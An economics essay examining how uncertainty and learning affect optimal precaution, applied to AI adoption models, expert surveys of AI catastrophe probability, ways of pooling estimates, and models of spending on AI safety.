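This is the exposure problem from the discussion of risky technologies. People choose how much exposure C to accept at an uncertain net return of 1 − θ, and their earlier consumption acts like a debt of kc₁. Prevention means consuming less in the first period, which reduces this debt. The value of prevention therefore depends on the expected marginal utility of consumption in the second period.

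Scientific progress affects that marginal utility in two opposing ways. People will accept more exposure after good news and less after bad news, so they will be better off on average. This wealth effect gives them less reason to sacrifice now. But because their exposure will depend on the news, their future consumption will also vary more. Prudent people prepare for that variability by consuming less in the first period, which Gollier and colleagues call the precautionary effect.

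The wealth effect is stronger when absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, is higher. The precautionary effect is stronger when absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, is higher. Expected scientific progress raises early prevention only if

P > 2A.

We can see where the 2 comes from by considering a small risk. Let m be the average net return on exposure after the news and s² its variance, which the news barely changes. People then choose an exposure of about m/(As²). Substituting this into a second-order approximation of expected marginal utility gives

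v′·[1 − m²/s² + (P/2A)·m²/s²].

The term −m²/s² is the wealth effect, and the term with P is the precautionary effect. More informative news spreads out m and so raises the average of m². Expected marginal utility therefore rises if P/2A is greater than 1 and falls if it is less. The 2 comes from the factor of one half that multiplies the variability of consumption in the approximation.

The condition P > 2A is stronger than prudence, which requires only that P be positive. It is also stronger than the common assumption that people become less risk averse as they get richer, which requires only that P exceed A.

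With constant relative risk aversion, A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c, so P exceeds 2A only when γ is below 1. When γ is 1, the two effects cancel, so expected scientific progress makes no difference. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100. The climate and pension models described earlier used values of 4.3 and 10, at which expected progress is a reason to do less prevention now.

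The condition is sufficient as well as necessary if the risk is small, if θ can take only two values, or if utility is in the HARA family. These are the utility functions for which 1/A is linear in consumption, including constant relative risk aversion. Gollier and colleagues proved that, for any other utility function, better information raises early consumption in some cases and lowers it in others.

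### What their irreversibility constraint adds

In the model so far, people can remove toxic material in the second period if the news is bad enough. Gollier and colleagues then add the constraint that c₂ can't be negative, so the stock can't shrink faster than it decays naturally. Bad news is now worse for people who consumed a lot earlier, because they may want a smaller stock than they can reach.

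They illustrate this with a utility function with constant relative risk aversion over 100 + c in both periods, k = 0.9, and θ equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.15. The table gives our own solutions for first-period consumption when the scientists' finding is right 70 per cent of the time. Lower consumption means more prevention.

| γ | No news expected | News expected, people can remove the stock | News expected, people can't remove the stock |
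|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

(Gollier and colleagues give about 4 where we find 2.3, but the direction is the same.)

In every row, a society that expects news consumes less if it can't remove the stock. When γ is 0.5, this constraint adds to the precautionary effect. When γ is 1, it is the only reason for more prevention. When γ is 2, it offsets most of the wealth effect, but the society that expects news still consumes slightly more than the one that doesn't. In the simulations for that γ, a little more information could lower or raise consumption, depending on how much people already expected to learn.

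Gollier and colleagues suggest that this may explain why learning hardly affects today's best policy in several climate models. Many of those models used logarithmic utility (γ = 1) and had no binding irreversibility constraint. In *Option Value and Precaution*, Gollier and Treich (2012) conclude that the irreversibility effect fits with precaution, but that other effects, such as the desire to transfer wealth to a more uncertain future, leave the general case for precaution with a "weak economic basis".

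### Three models of learning about AI

Economists have recently applied these ideas to AI. The main models are in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024), and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026). Their recommendations differ largely because of their different assumptions about learning and irreversibility.

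| | Who learns | From what | Can people undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Society as a whole | Time passing without a disaster | Only in sectors that can still switch back |
| Gans | The regulator | Use of the technology, or laboratory tests | Yes in one version, no in the other |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | The firm and the regulator, with the firm knowing at least as much | Both larger scale and the passage of time | No, because the firm can't reduce the scale |

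### Gradual adoption

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, AI is either safe or could cause a disaster, and nobody knows which. If a disaster is possible, it arrives at a constant rate that doesn't depend on how many sectors of the economy use AI. When it arrives, each sector using AI may be unable to return to the old technology, in which case it suffers continuing damage. As years pass without a disaster, society becomes more confident that AI is safe, and more sectors should adopt it.

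Their example starts with a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is possible. If it is, the expected wait is 20 years, and half of the sectors using AI would be unable to switch back to the old technology. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Output grows by 2 per cent a year with the old technology. If AI raises that to 2.6 per cent, it is best to take about 40 years to reach full adoption. If AI raises it to 3.8 per cent, it is best to take almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption because the damage grows with AI's capabilities, and because the output lost in a short delay is small compared with the future output of a fast-growing economy.

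To check whether uncertainty is what makes adoption slow here, we can compare two planners who both put the chance of a disaster in the first year at about 1 per cent. One is sure that the rate is 1 per cent a year and will stay there. The other, as in the example, thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the rate is 5 per cent a year and an 80 per cent chance that it is zero.

In this model, both planners should adopt AI equally fast at first. Using AI this year exposes a sector only to this year's risk of disaster, because sectors can switch back freely until a disaster happens. After 20 years without one, the unsure planner thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that a disaster is possible and speeds up adoption. The sure planner learns nothing from those years and, by our calculation, would never use AI in more than 70 per cent of sectors, or 10 per cent in the case with faster growth.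 The slow start therefore comes from the average risk, and uncertainty about the rate makes later adoption faster.

Uncertainty about the size of the damage has the opposite effect. Acemoglu and Lensman note that any chance of large damage lengthens the best delay, even if expected damage is small. If the damage turns out to be smaller than AI's benefits, sectors can keep using AI, and being unable to switch back may cause them no loss. If the damage turns out to be large, being unable to switch back causes a large loss. The loss is therefore convex in the damage, so a wider spread of possible damage around the same average raises the expected loss.

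They also find that private firms that bear only part of the damage adopt AI too quickly. A regulator could then keep AI out of the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk looks low enough.

### When learning favours faster adoption

Gans objects that Acemoglu and Lensman's model lets society learn about AI without using it. He calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing. In his two-period model, a regulator chooses what share of possible uses to allow in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share allowed. Finding no harm makes the regulator more optimistic.

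When the regulator can reverse adoption, learning by doing favours faster adoption. With a benefit of 10 a period, a possible harm of 18 and a discount factor of 0.9, she should allow full use as long as the probability of harm is below 70 per cent. If she learned nothing from use, the limit would be 56 per cent. Lab learning does not affect adoption in the first period, because she will get the same information however much use she allows.

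When the regulator can't reverse adoption, the result depends on what she would have done without learning. Suppose a harm of 18 has an even chance of being real. Expected harm is then below the benefit, so without learning she would allow full use at once. By our calculation, learning by doing leads her to allow only 64 per cent of uses at first, which gives her a good chance of finding any harm without committing everything. If the possible harm is 21, expected harm is above the benefit, and she would allow nothing without learning. Learning by doing leads her to allow 45 per cent. Lab learning would also slow her down when the possible harm is 18, but it would not persuade her to start when it is 21.

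How we can realistically learn about a harm depends on the kind of harm it is. Gans thinks laboratory tests work less well when AI changes how people behave. For example, a test may show that students can use AI to cheat without showing how schools will adapt. He is mainly concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which he distinguishes from the catastrophic risks people associate with more general AI. His case for learning through use therefore doesn't automatically extend to catastrophic risks.

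A limited trial can combine the two kinds of learning. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a regulator who can either release an algorithm at once or test it first in a restricted setting known as a sandbox. After a test, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. Testing gives information from use while exposing fewer people to the harm, but it can't reveal harms that appear only at full scale.

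### Adaptive speed limits

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, information about a technology comes both from using it and from the passage of time. A firm chooses how far to scale up the technology in each period and can never scale it back down. Staying small for longer lets the firm stop there if bad news arrives. The firm is more eager to expand than society is, because it bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain.

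The regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm wants or what it will learn. She judges each policy by how it performs in the worst case over these two unknowns, as a maxmin planner would, but she still assigns an ordinary probability to the technology being dangerous.

The best policy by this standard is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far she would scale the technology in each period if she controlled it and had only her own information. That level is the cap, which she raises over time as the evidence allows. The firm can choose any level up to the cap.

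No policy can guarantee the regulator a better result than her own plan, because the firm might know nothing that she doesn't. The cap guarantees at least as good a result because the firm will stop short of it only for a good reason, such as private bad news or the value of waiting for more information. Since society has more to lose than the firm if the technology is dangerous, society gains at least as much from the firm's restraint as the firm does. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the cap is also the only policy that provides this guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

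The theorem shows that the policy should be a cap, but the level of the cap depends on the regulator's beliefs and on what she expects to learn. In our two-period example, deployment is irreversible and news arrives whether or not anything is deployed. The regulator would set the first-period cap at zero if the harm could be either 0 or 18, but would allow full deployment immediately if it could be either 8 or 10. A wider spread can therefore tighten the limit even when average harm is the same. If news came only from deployment, she would allow at least some use in both cases.

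Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because continued scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. They leave open where the limits should be and who should set them. Their result also holds if people can make a dangerous technology safe over time, as long as this is no easier at a larger scale. People may not know how much safety work a delay would allow, and Gan builds a model of pacing around that uncertainty.

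## Is growing uncertainty about AI danger a wider spread or a higher average?

Someone who has become less certain about the danger from AI might say that the chance of catastrophe is "about 1 per cent, but it could be far higher or far lower". If the range widens while the central estimate stays at 1 per cent, the average usually rises, because a probability of 1 per cent can fall by only one percentage point but can rise by 99. When prevention would remove the same share of the danger whatever its probability, its value depends on the average, not on the width of the range.

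### A wider range around a fixed middle

A lognormal distribution is a convenient way to describe such a belief. The logarithm of the probability follows a bell curve, so a probability ten times higher than the median is as likely as one ten times lower. If σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, the mean is

median × e^(σ²/2).

The mean therefore rises with σ even if the median never moves.

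| Median | σ | Middle 90 per cent of the belief | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.19 to 5.2% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 2 | 0.04 to 27% | 7.4% |
| 0.22% | 2 | 0.01 to 6.0% | 1.6% |

(The formula ignores the fact that a probability can't exceed 100 per cent. With that cap, the 7.4 per cent falls to 5.6.)

Raising σ from 1 to 2 while the median stays at 1 per cent more than quadruples the mean, to 7.4 per cent, so this is not a mean-preserving spread. A planner whose belief changed in this way should take more precaution, but so should one who became certain that the probability was 7.4 per cent.

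To keep the mean at 1.6 per cent, the median has to fall to 0.22 per cent, as in the last row. A planner who became more uncertain but kept the same average would therefore say that the danger was probably smaller than it had seemed, with a longer tail of bad possibilities. Most people probably don't mean this when they say they have become more uncertain about AI.

More uncertainty can lower the average estimate of someone who already thinks catastrophe is likely. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 90 per cent, or odds of nine to one, then decides that the odds are equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower. The probability is now either 98.9 or 47.4 per cent, and the average falls to 73 per cent. The same doubt about an estimate of 1 per cent raises the average to 4.6 per cent.

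### Has the average moved?

The longest series of surveys covers researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of the questions in the 2023 round were identical to those from 2016 and 2022, so the answers are easier to compare over time. In one question, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

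In October 2023, 1,321 researchers answered this question. Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a standard deviation of 23 points, with the middle 90 per cent of answers running from zero to 70 per cent. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the next round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median doubled to 10 per cent, but the mean rose only to 18.3 per cent.

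If every researcher had added five points, the mean would have risen by five too. The middle of the distribution seems to have moved up more than the top. The doubling of the median also looks more dramatic than it is. Across three wordings of the question in 2024, 51 per cent of respondents answered at least 10 per cent, so the median would have been below 10 if slightly more than one respondent in a hundred had answered 9 instead of 10. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in 2023 the share who answered at least 10 per cent was between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording.

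The mean rose by only about two points, so chance could explain some of the rise. If answers varied as much in 2024 as in 2023, the standard error of the difference would be at least 0.9 points. The respondents may also have differed between the two years. Only about a tenth of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and those at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less.

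So the average has probably risen a little. The spread could have widened or narrowed, and we can't tell which from Portfolio, which gives the shares of answers above 10 and 25 per cent but no standard deviation. Many different upper tails would fit those shares. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts frames the question. That objection applies more to the level of the answers than to the change between rounds, which would stay about the same if the framing inflated every round by a similar amount.

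Comparisons between different surveys are less reliable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 per cent among people at a Harvard event, who answered an adapted version of the same question before it began. The difference from the 16.2 per cent in 2023 may not reflect a rise in concern, because these people had chosen to attend an event about the danger and picked from ranges instead of giving a number. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 per cent found this very plausible and 33.3 per cent somewhat plausible, but it isn't possible to calculate a mean or a spread from answers in words.

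### How bad an outcome, and under what conditions?

Estimates also depend on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For 18 of these risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10 per cent if nobody took further measures. Catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or harm such as the collapse of democratic norms, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains. The experts were also unsure about severity, and spread their probability over both the middle and the top of the scale, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

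The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about a much worse event, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The table gives their median answers from May and June 2026, as reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

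News might raise the average while making a planner less uncertain. Suppose a planner accepts the two medians for 2100 and, for simplicity, considers only slow and rapid progress. If the planner thinks they are equally likely, the probability of catastrophe averages 6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the planner then becomes 80 per cent sure that progress will be rapid, the average rises to 8.4 per cent and the standard deviation falls to 3.2 points, so the planner has more reason for prevention despite being less uncertain.

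The panel's forecasts of progress don't supply the weights for this calculation. The average expert gave the rapid scenario 23 per cent, but that was an estimate of what share of the panel would later pick that scenario as the closest match, not the probability that it would happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* drew a correction on this point.

We also can't learn much about how forecasters' views have changed by comparing the figures in the table with the institute's 2022 tournament, because the questions differ. According to Hadshar, the tournament involved 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts). IDM puts the tournament's estimate of human extinction from AI this century at about 3 per cent. The 2026 question also covers disasters that most of humanity would survive, and it assumes a particular pace of progress.

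### Disagreement is not the same as uncertainty

When a survey collects one number from each person, the spread of answers measures how much people disagree, not how unsure each of them is. Suppose one expert is sure that the probability of catastrophe is 5 per cent and another is sure that it is 15. Their survey answers would differ. If instead each expert thought 5 and 15 per cent equally likely, both might answer 10, and the survey would show no disagreement. Yet a planner who trusted the experts equally would have the same belief in both situations, giving even odds to 5 and 15 per cent.

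For a planner who gives every expert equal weight, the total variance is the variance of the experts' averages (their disagreement) plus the average variance of each expert's own belief (their individual uncertainty). In the example, disagreement accounts for all of the variance when the experts are sure and none of it when they are unsure. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) asked for ranges as well as single estimates, and found that disagreement and individual uncertainty each made up about half of the total variation across its questions. AI Impacts' single estimates can show only disagreement, so even a complete set of its answers would not show whether individual researchers had become less sure.

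Disagreement can also shrink while individual uncertainty grows. Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models and asked each for a best estimate and a 90 per cent interval. The best estimates had a standard deviation of 5.5 points among models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 points among later ones. But newer models gave intervals that reached higher, though their best estimates were not clearly higher or lower. Kauk warns that the answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published surveys of experts, so they are weak evidence about the danger.

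The same experiment shows that a mean-preserving spread is hard to recognise from what someone reports. At maximum reasoning, the models put the upper end of the interval 2.7 points higher on average than at medium reasoning, while their best estimates barely moved. If a best estimate is the mean of a belief, the average stayed about the same, but if it is the median, the longer upper tail probably means that the average rose. People who say "my estimate hasn't changed, but I'm less sure" also leave it unclear whether their average has risen.

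### How pooling changes the answer

A planner who consults several people has to choose a way to combine their estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 11 well-known people's estimates of the chance of doom from AI, from less than 0.01 per cent (the AI scientist Yann LeCun) to 99.9 per cent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). These people didn't all mean the same thing by doom, and they are not a representative sample, but their estimates illustrate how much the combined figure depends on the method. For the table, we took the midpoint of each range and replaced open-ended estimates with their limits, so "above 95 per cent" became 95. LeCun's estimate could also mean 0.0001 per cent, so the last column shows the results with that figure instead of 0.01.

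| Method | Pooled estimate | With the lower figure for LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 41% | 41% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 36% | 27% |
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of the probabilities | 16% | 11% |

The arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by 11. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the eleventh root, so the effect of changing an estimate depends on the ratio between its old and new values. Changing LeCun's estimate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point therefore cuts the geometric mean of the probabilities by a third. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, and some researchers in the 2023 survey answered zero.

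If the planner thinks each of the 11 experts is equally likely to be right, the overall chance of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of their estimates. This follows from the reduction of compound lotteries, with the choice of expert as the first stage. A planner who has good reason to think some of the experts are badly mistaken can give them less weight, which is clearer than choosing a formula that happens to shrink their influence.

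Pooling can also hide a change in the average. The geometric mean of a lognormal belief equals its median, so in the earlier table it would have stayed at 1 per cent when σ rose from 1 to 2, even though the expected danger more than quadrupled. Someone who tracked expert opinion with a geometric mean or a median could therefore report that only the spread had grown, even if the arithmetic mean of the same answers was much higher than before.

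### When most possibilities are safe

The same problem arises when one person estimates the separate steps towards a catastrophe. In the 2022 essay *Dissolving AI Risk*, Froolow argued that uncertainty about each step puts most of the probability on worlds where the risk is low.

Suppose a catastrophe requires four things to happen, and a planner thinks the probability of each is equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent, independently of the others. The table gives our calculation of what this implies.

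| Number of steps with a probability of 90% | Chance of this | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 65.6% |
| 3 | 4 in 16 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 6 in 16 | 0.81% |
| 1 | 4 in 16 | 0.09% |
| 0 | 1 in 16 | 0.01% |

There is a 69 per cent chance that the risk is below 1 per cent. The median and the geometric mean are both 0.81 per cent. But the arithmetic mean is 6.25 per cent, the same as if the planner were certain that each step had a 50 per cent chance. About two thirds of that average comes from the one case in 16 in which all four steps are likely.

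Froolow's observation about where the probability lies is therefore compatible with a high average. It is reassuring only if we measure the danger by the median or the geometric mean. If prevention removes a fixed share of the risk, the planner in the example should act as if the probability were 6.25 per cent. Knowing that most worlds are safe would still help if the planner could find out which kind of world this is before choosing.

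The assumption that the steps are independent matters much more here. If one unknown fact, such as how hard AI systems are to control, made all four steps likely or all four unlikely, the probability of catastrophe would be either 65.6 or 0.01 per cent. The average would be 32.8 per cent, even though the planner's beliefs about each step hadn't changed. In a model like this, greater uncertainty about a shared cause can greatly raise the average danger.

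### What public arguments from uncertainty rely on

Many public warnings about AI rely on how likely a catastrophe is. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also estimates at least 10 per cent, and Geoffrey Irving, who used to work there and at OpenAI, about half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. If these estimates are right, they justify a great deal of prevention, however wide the range of beliefs behind them. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the researcher Paul Christiano "now sees" a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in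 the very near term. That sounds like a higher estimate, at least for the near term, and not only a wider range.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, combined two arguments in September 2026. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as calling a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", and as saying that nobody knows how to estimate it and that we should be cautious. The 10 per cent is a claim about the average, and would be enough to justify caution. His remark that nobody can estimate the danger is about ambiguity, and supports extra caution for someone who dislikes unknown probabilities, provided that prevention works in the bad cases. But it also gives us less reason to trust the 10 per cent estimate.

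In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make a related legal case for regulation. They argue that the precautionary principle and the right to life give states a duty under international law to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Most experts who warn of extinction, they say, don't claim it is very likely, only that the risk is unclear and nobody can rule it out. They conclude that because the possible harm is so large, a lack of scientific certainty can't excuse inaction.

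This is a good answer to anyone who would do nothing until the evidence is conclusive, because that policy treats an uncertain danger as if its average were zero. But it doesn't show that more uncertainty calls for more regulation. The argument relies mostly on multiplying a probability above zero by an enormous loss, which is an argument from the average. A probability above zero could be one in a billion or one in ten, and the best amount of prevention is very different in each case. The principle's concern with irreversible harm depends on learning, since keeping options open is worth more when people expect to know more later.

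Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts can't yet list the catastrophes AI might cause, let alone give each a probability. They propose a repeated process in which one group writes detailed scenarios and insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The United States already requires something similar for terrorism. In 2024, insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

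Whether a new scenario raises the average depends on what the planner had already assumed. Suppose the known scenarios have an expected loss of 10 and somebody describes a new one with an expected loss of 3. If the planner had counted only known scenarios, the total rises to 13. If the planner had already added 5 for unknown dangers, the total was 15, and it might stay there because the new scenario accounts for 3 of that 5. Carpenter and colleagues expect their process to correct estimates that omit anything that hasn't happened yet, and also to restrain excessive pessimism about implausible stories.

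People who want regulators to wait for better knowledge rely on learning too. Koh and Sanguanmoo, for example, judge the 2023 call for a pause premature because of what people learned from continued scaling. The case for waiting holds only if warnings arrive before the worst harm. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert on the panel gave a 62 per cent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. But optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, so a warning is less useful if it comes while AI is advancing quickly.

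## What do economic models of AI catastrophe say about uncertainty?

Economists have built several models of how to act on a given belief about AI catastrophe. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) examines how long to use a technology that brings both faster growth and a risk of extinction. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) examines how much to spend on making AI safer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) considers how much a planner would pay to avoid the risk. Gan combines a limit on danger with a limit on delay, and uses Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner's distinction between risk that grows with time and risk that grows with progress. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) studies developers who race each other.

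These economists mostly report the best choice for given parameters, not how that choice changes when a parameter becomes more uncertain but keeps the same average. We therefore inferred the last column of the table from the convexity test.

| Model | Choice | Uncertain quantity | Where it enters | Effect of a spread on precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, *The AI Dilemma* | Years of AI use | Yearly hazard | Chance of surviving all those years | Lowers it |
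| The same | The same | Growth from AI | Utility of later consumption | None with logarithmic utility; raises it when γ is 2 |
| Jones, *How Much Should We Spend* | Spending on safety | Size of the risk | Multiplies the benefit of spending | None |
| The same | The same | Effectiveness of spending | Exponent of the remaining risk | Lowers it at the baseline |
| Growiec and Prettner | Payment to avoid extinction | One-time probability | Multiplies the loss | None |
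| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Speed of progress | Hazard per year | Multiplies the time taken | Very little |
| Gan | Safety research under two limits | Productivity of that research | Exponent of the remaining hazard | Raises it if the lowest possible productivity falls |
| Tan | When to deploy | Size of the catastrophe | Everyone's loss | None |

### Trading growth against survival

Jones's *The AI Dilemma* models a world in which each year of AI use makes people richer but might kill everyone. With logarithmic utility, the planner uses AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold, and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction, according to a summary by the Markus Academy (2023), a Princeton lecture series. She stops when the lives at risk are worth more than further growth, which happens because richer people value survival more highly relative to extra consumption.

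We can reproduce these figures with growth g of 10 per cent a year and a hazard δ of 1 per cent a year. If consumption starts at 1 and the planner uses AI for T years, she maximises

e^(−δT)·(6 + gT).

The first factor is the chance of survival, and the second is utility, which equals 6 plus the logarithm of consumption. The 6 means that a year of life is initially worth six years' consumption. One more year adds g to utility but carries an expected loss of δ(6 + gT), and the two are equal when T is 40.

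Now suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 per cent, and the planner must choose a stopping date at the start. The average is still 1 per cent, but the best date moves from 40 years to about 56, and the chance of extinction she accepts rises from 33 to about 40 per cent. The stopping date matters only if people are still alive by then, which is more likely if the hazard is low. Uncertainty about the yearly hazard therefore leads to less precaution. If the danger came all at once, only its average probability would matter, as before.

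The results depend much more on risk aversion. Jones finds that planners become far more cautious when relative risk aversion, γ, is 2 or more, because utility then has an upper limit. Suppose we replace the utility function with 7 − 1/c, for which γ is 2 and a year of life has the same initial value. The planner now uses AI for only 4.5 years and accepts a 4 per cent chance of extinction. Unlimited wealth would raise utility only from 6 to 7, so she would never accept a risk above one in seven. Jones reports the same caution in scenarios where AI causes a singularity, an explosion of economic growth.

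With γ at 2, the same spread in the hazard lengthens the best period of AI use only from 4.5 to 4.6 years. If growth is instead equally likely to be zero or 20 per cent, the best period falls to 2.4 years, because very fast growth adds little once people are rich. With logarithmic utility, the spread in growth has no effect, because utility is linear in g. Whether uncertainty lengthens or shortens AI use therefore depends on which parameter is uncertain and on how much people value being very rich.

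Growiec and Prettner compare several possible futures. In the best, an AI that shares human goals produces enormous wealth. In others, an AI that doesn't share them takes control, and humanity dies out either at once or later. They find that a planner would pay a great deal to prevent extinction even if its probability is low. She may prefer not to develop such an AI if nobody can reduce the risk to zero. This last result reverses only if utility has no upper limit, and even then she would pay heavily for safety.

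In these models, the case for precaution rests on the average probability of extinction, and uncertainty around that average can weaken the case when extinction may come later. Suppose utility is constant over time and the planner discounts it at 2 per cent a year. A known extinction hazard of 1 per cent a year removes a third of the value of the future. If the hazard is equally likely to be zero or 2 per cent, the average is still 1 per cent, but the expected loss is only a quarter, so the planner would give up less to remove the hazard.

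### How much to spend on safety

Jones's 2025 article takes AI development as given and considers a single danger at the end of a period of about ten years. If society spends a share x of GDP on safety throughout the period, the chance of extinction is

(1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀·e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and α is the effectiveness of spending. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 per cent, φ is one half, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. With a value of $10 million per life and no weight on future generations, Jones calculates that the best amount to spend is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year.

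He then draws the parameters at random 10 million times, from these ranges:

- the initial risk, from zero to 2 per cent
- the share that spending could remove, from zero to 100 per cent
- the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, from zero to 99 per cent
- the value of a life, from $5 million to $15 million
- the length of the period, from 5 to 20 years

The best share of GDP averages 8.1 per cent across the draws. It is zero in 33 per cent of the draws and at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of them.

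The 8.1 per cent figure is an average of the best spending levels for different parameter values, each chosen by a planner who knows those values, so it has the same fault as the averaged climate policies. Using Jones's equations and ranges, we calculate that a planner who doesn't know the parameters would do best to spend about 10.6 per cent. A planner certain that each parameter equals its average would spend 14.4 per cent. Uncertainty therefore lowers spending here, but by less than the 8.1 per cent figure suggests.

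Uncertainty about the size of the danger plays no part in that reduction. The marginal benefit of spending is proportional to

δ₀·φ·V·αe^(−αx),

where V is the value of life. It is linear in δ₀, φ and V, so independent spreads in them leave the best single plan unchanged. The reduction comes from the effectiveness of spending and the length of the period. The term αe^(−αx) is concave in α as long as αx is below 2, and at the baseline it is about 1.1.

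In another set of draws, Jones widens the range for the initial risk to 0–10 per cent, and the average best share rises to 20.7 per cent. Widening the range also raises the average risk from 1 to 5 per cent. For a planner who has to choose once, only that higher average matters, not the greater uncertainty.

The percentages seem too high by the article's own valuation. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP reduces the chance of extinction by 0.25 percentage points. Jones values the rest of a person's life at about 120 years of consumption, after discounting, so this reduction is worth about 0.3 years of GDP, much less than it costs. Yet spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs 1.6 years of GDP. The problem seems to be that the March 2025 version measures the value of life in years of income but the cost of safety in ten-year periods.

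If we count both in years, spending is worthwhile only when the initial risk is above about 2.4 per cent, and the best share to spend is 15.8 per cent when the risk is 10 per cent, rather than 1 per cent. A risk of 5 per cent would justify spending 8.3 per cent. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers. On our reading, that conclusion holds only if the average risk is higher than his baseline, though many of the AI researchers surveyed give higher estimates. Changing the units doesn't alter the effect of a spread in the risk, because the benefit is still proportional to the risk.

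### Does slowing down reduce the danger?

A planner can also slow AI development. But Jones describes work by Aschenbrenner and Trammell suggesting that we may live in a "time of perils", in which people can build dangerous technology but can't yet afford to spend enough on safety. It may then be best to speed up and get through this period sooner. According to Gan, their *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026) separates risk that builds up over time from risk that comes with progress. An AI system in use might cause a catastrophe in any month, so that risk grows with time. Training a stronger system carries a risk that depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes.

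Suppose an advance takes 10 years at full speed. Each year adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard, and the advance itself adds 0.1 at any speed. The chance of catastrophe is then 18 per cent. If the advance takes 20 years instead, the chance rises to 26 per cent, because the yearly hazard accumulates for longer and the advance itself adds the same risk as before.

Uncertainty around the averages hardly affects this comparison. If the yearly hazard is equally likely to be zero or 0.02, slowing down adds 6.7 percentage points of risk instead of 7.8. If instead the risk from progress is uncertain and might be zero or 0.2, slowing down still adds 7.8. The averages themselves and what people do with the extra time matter much more.

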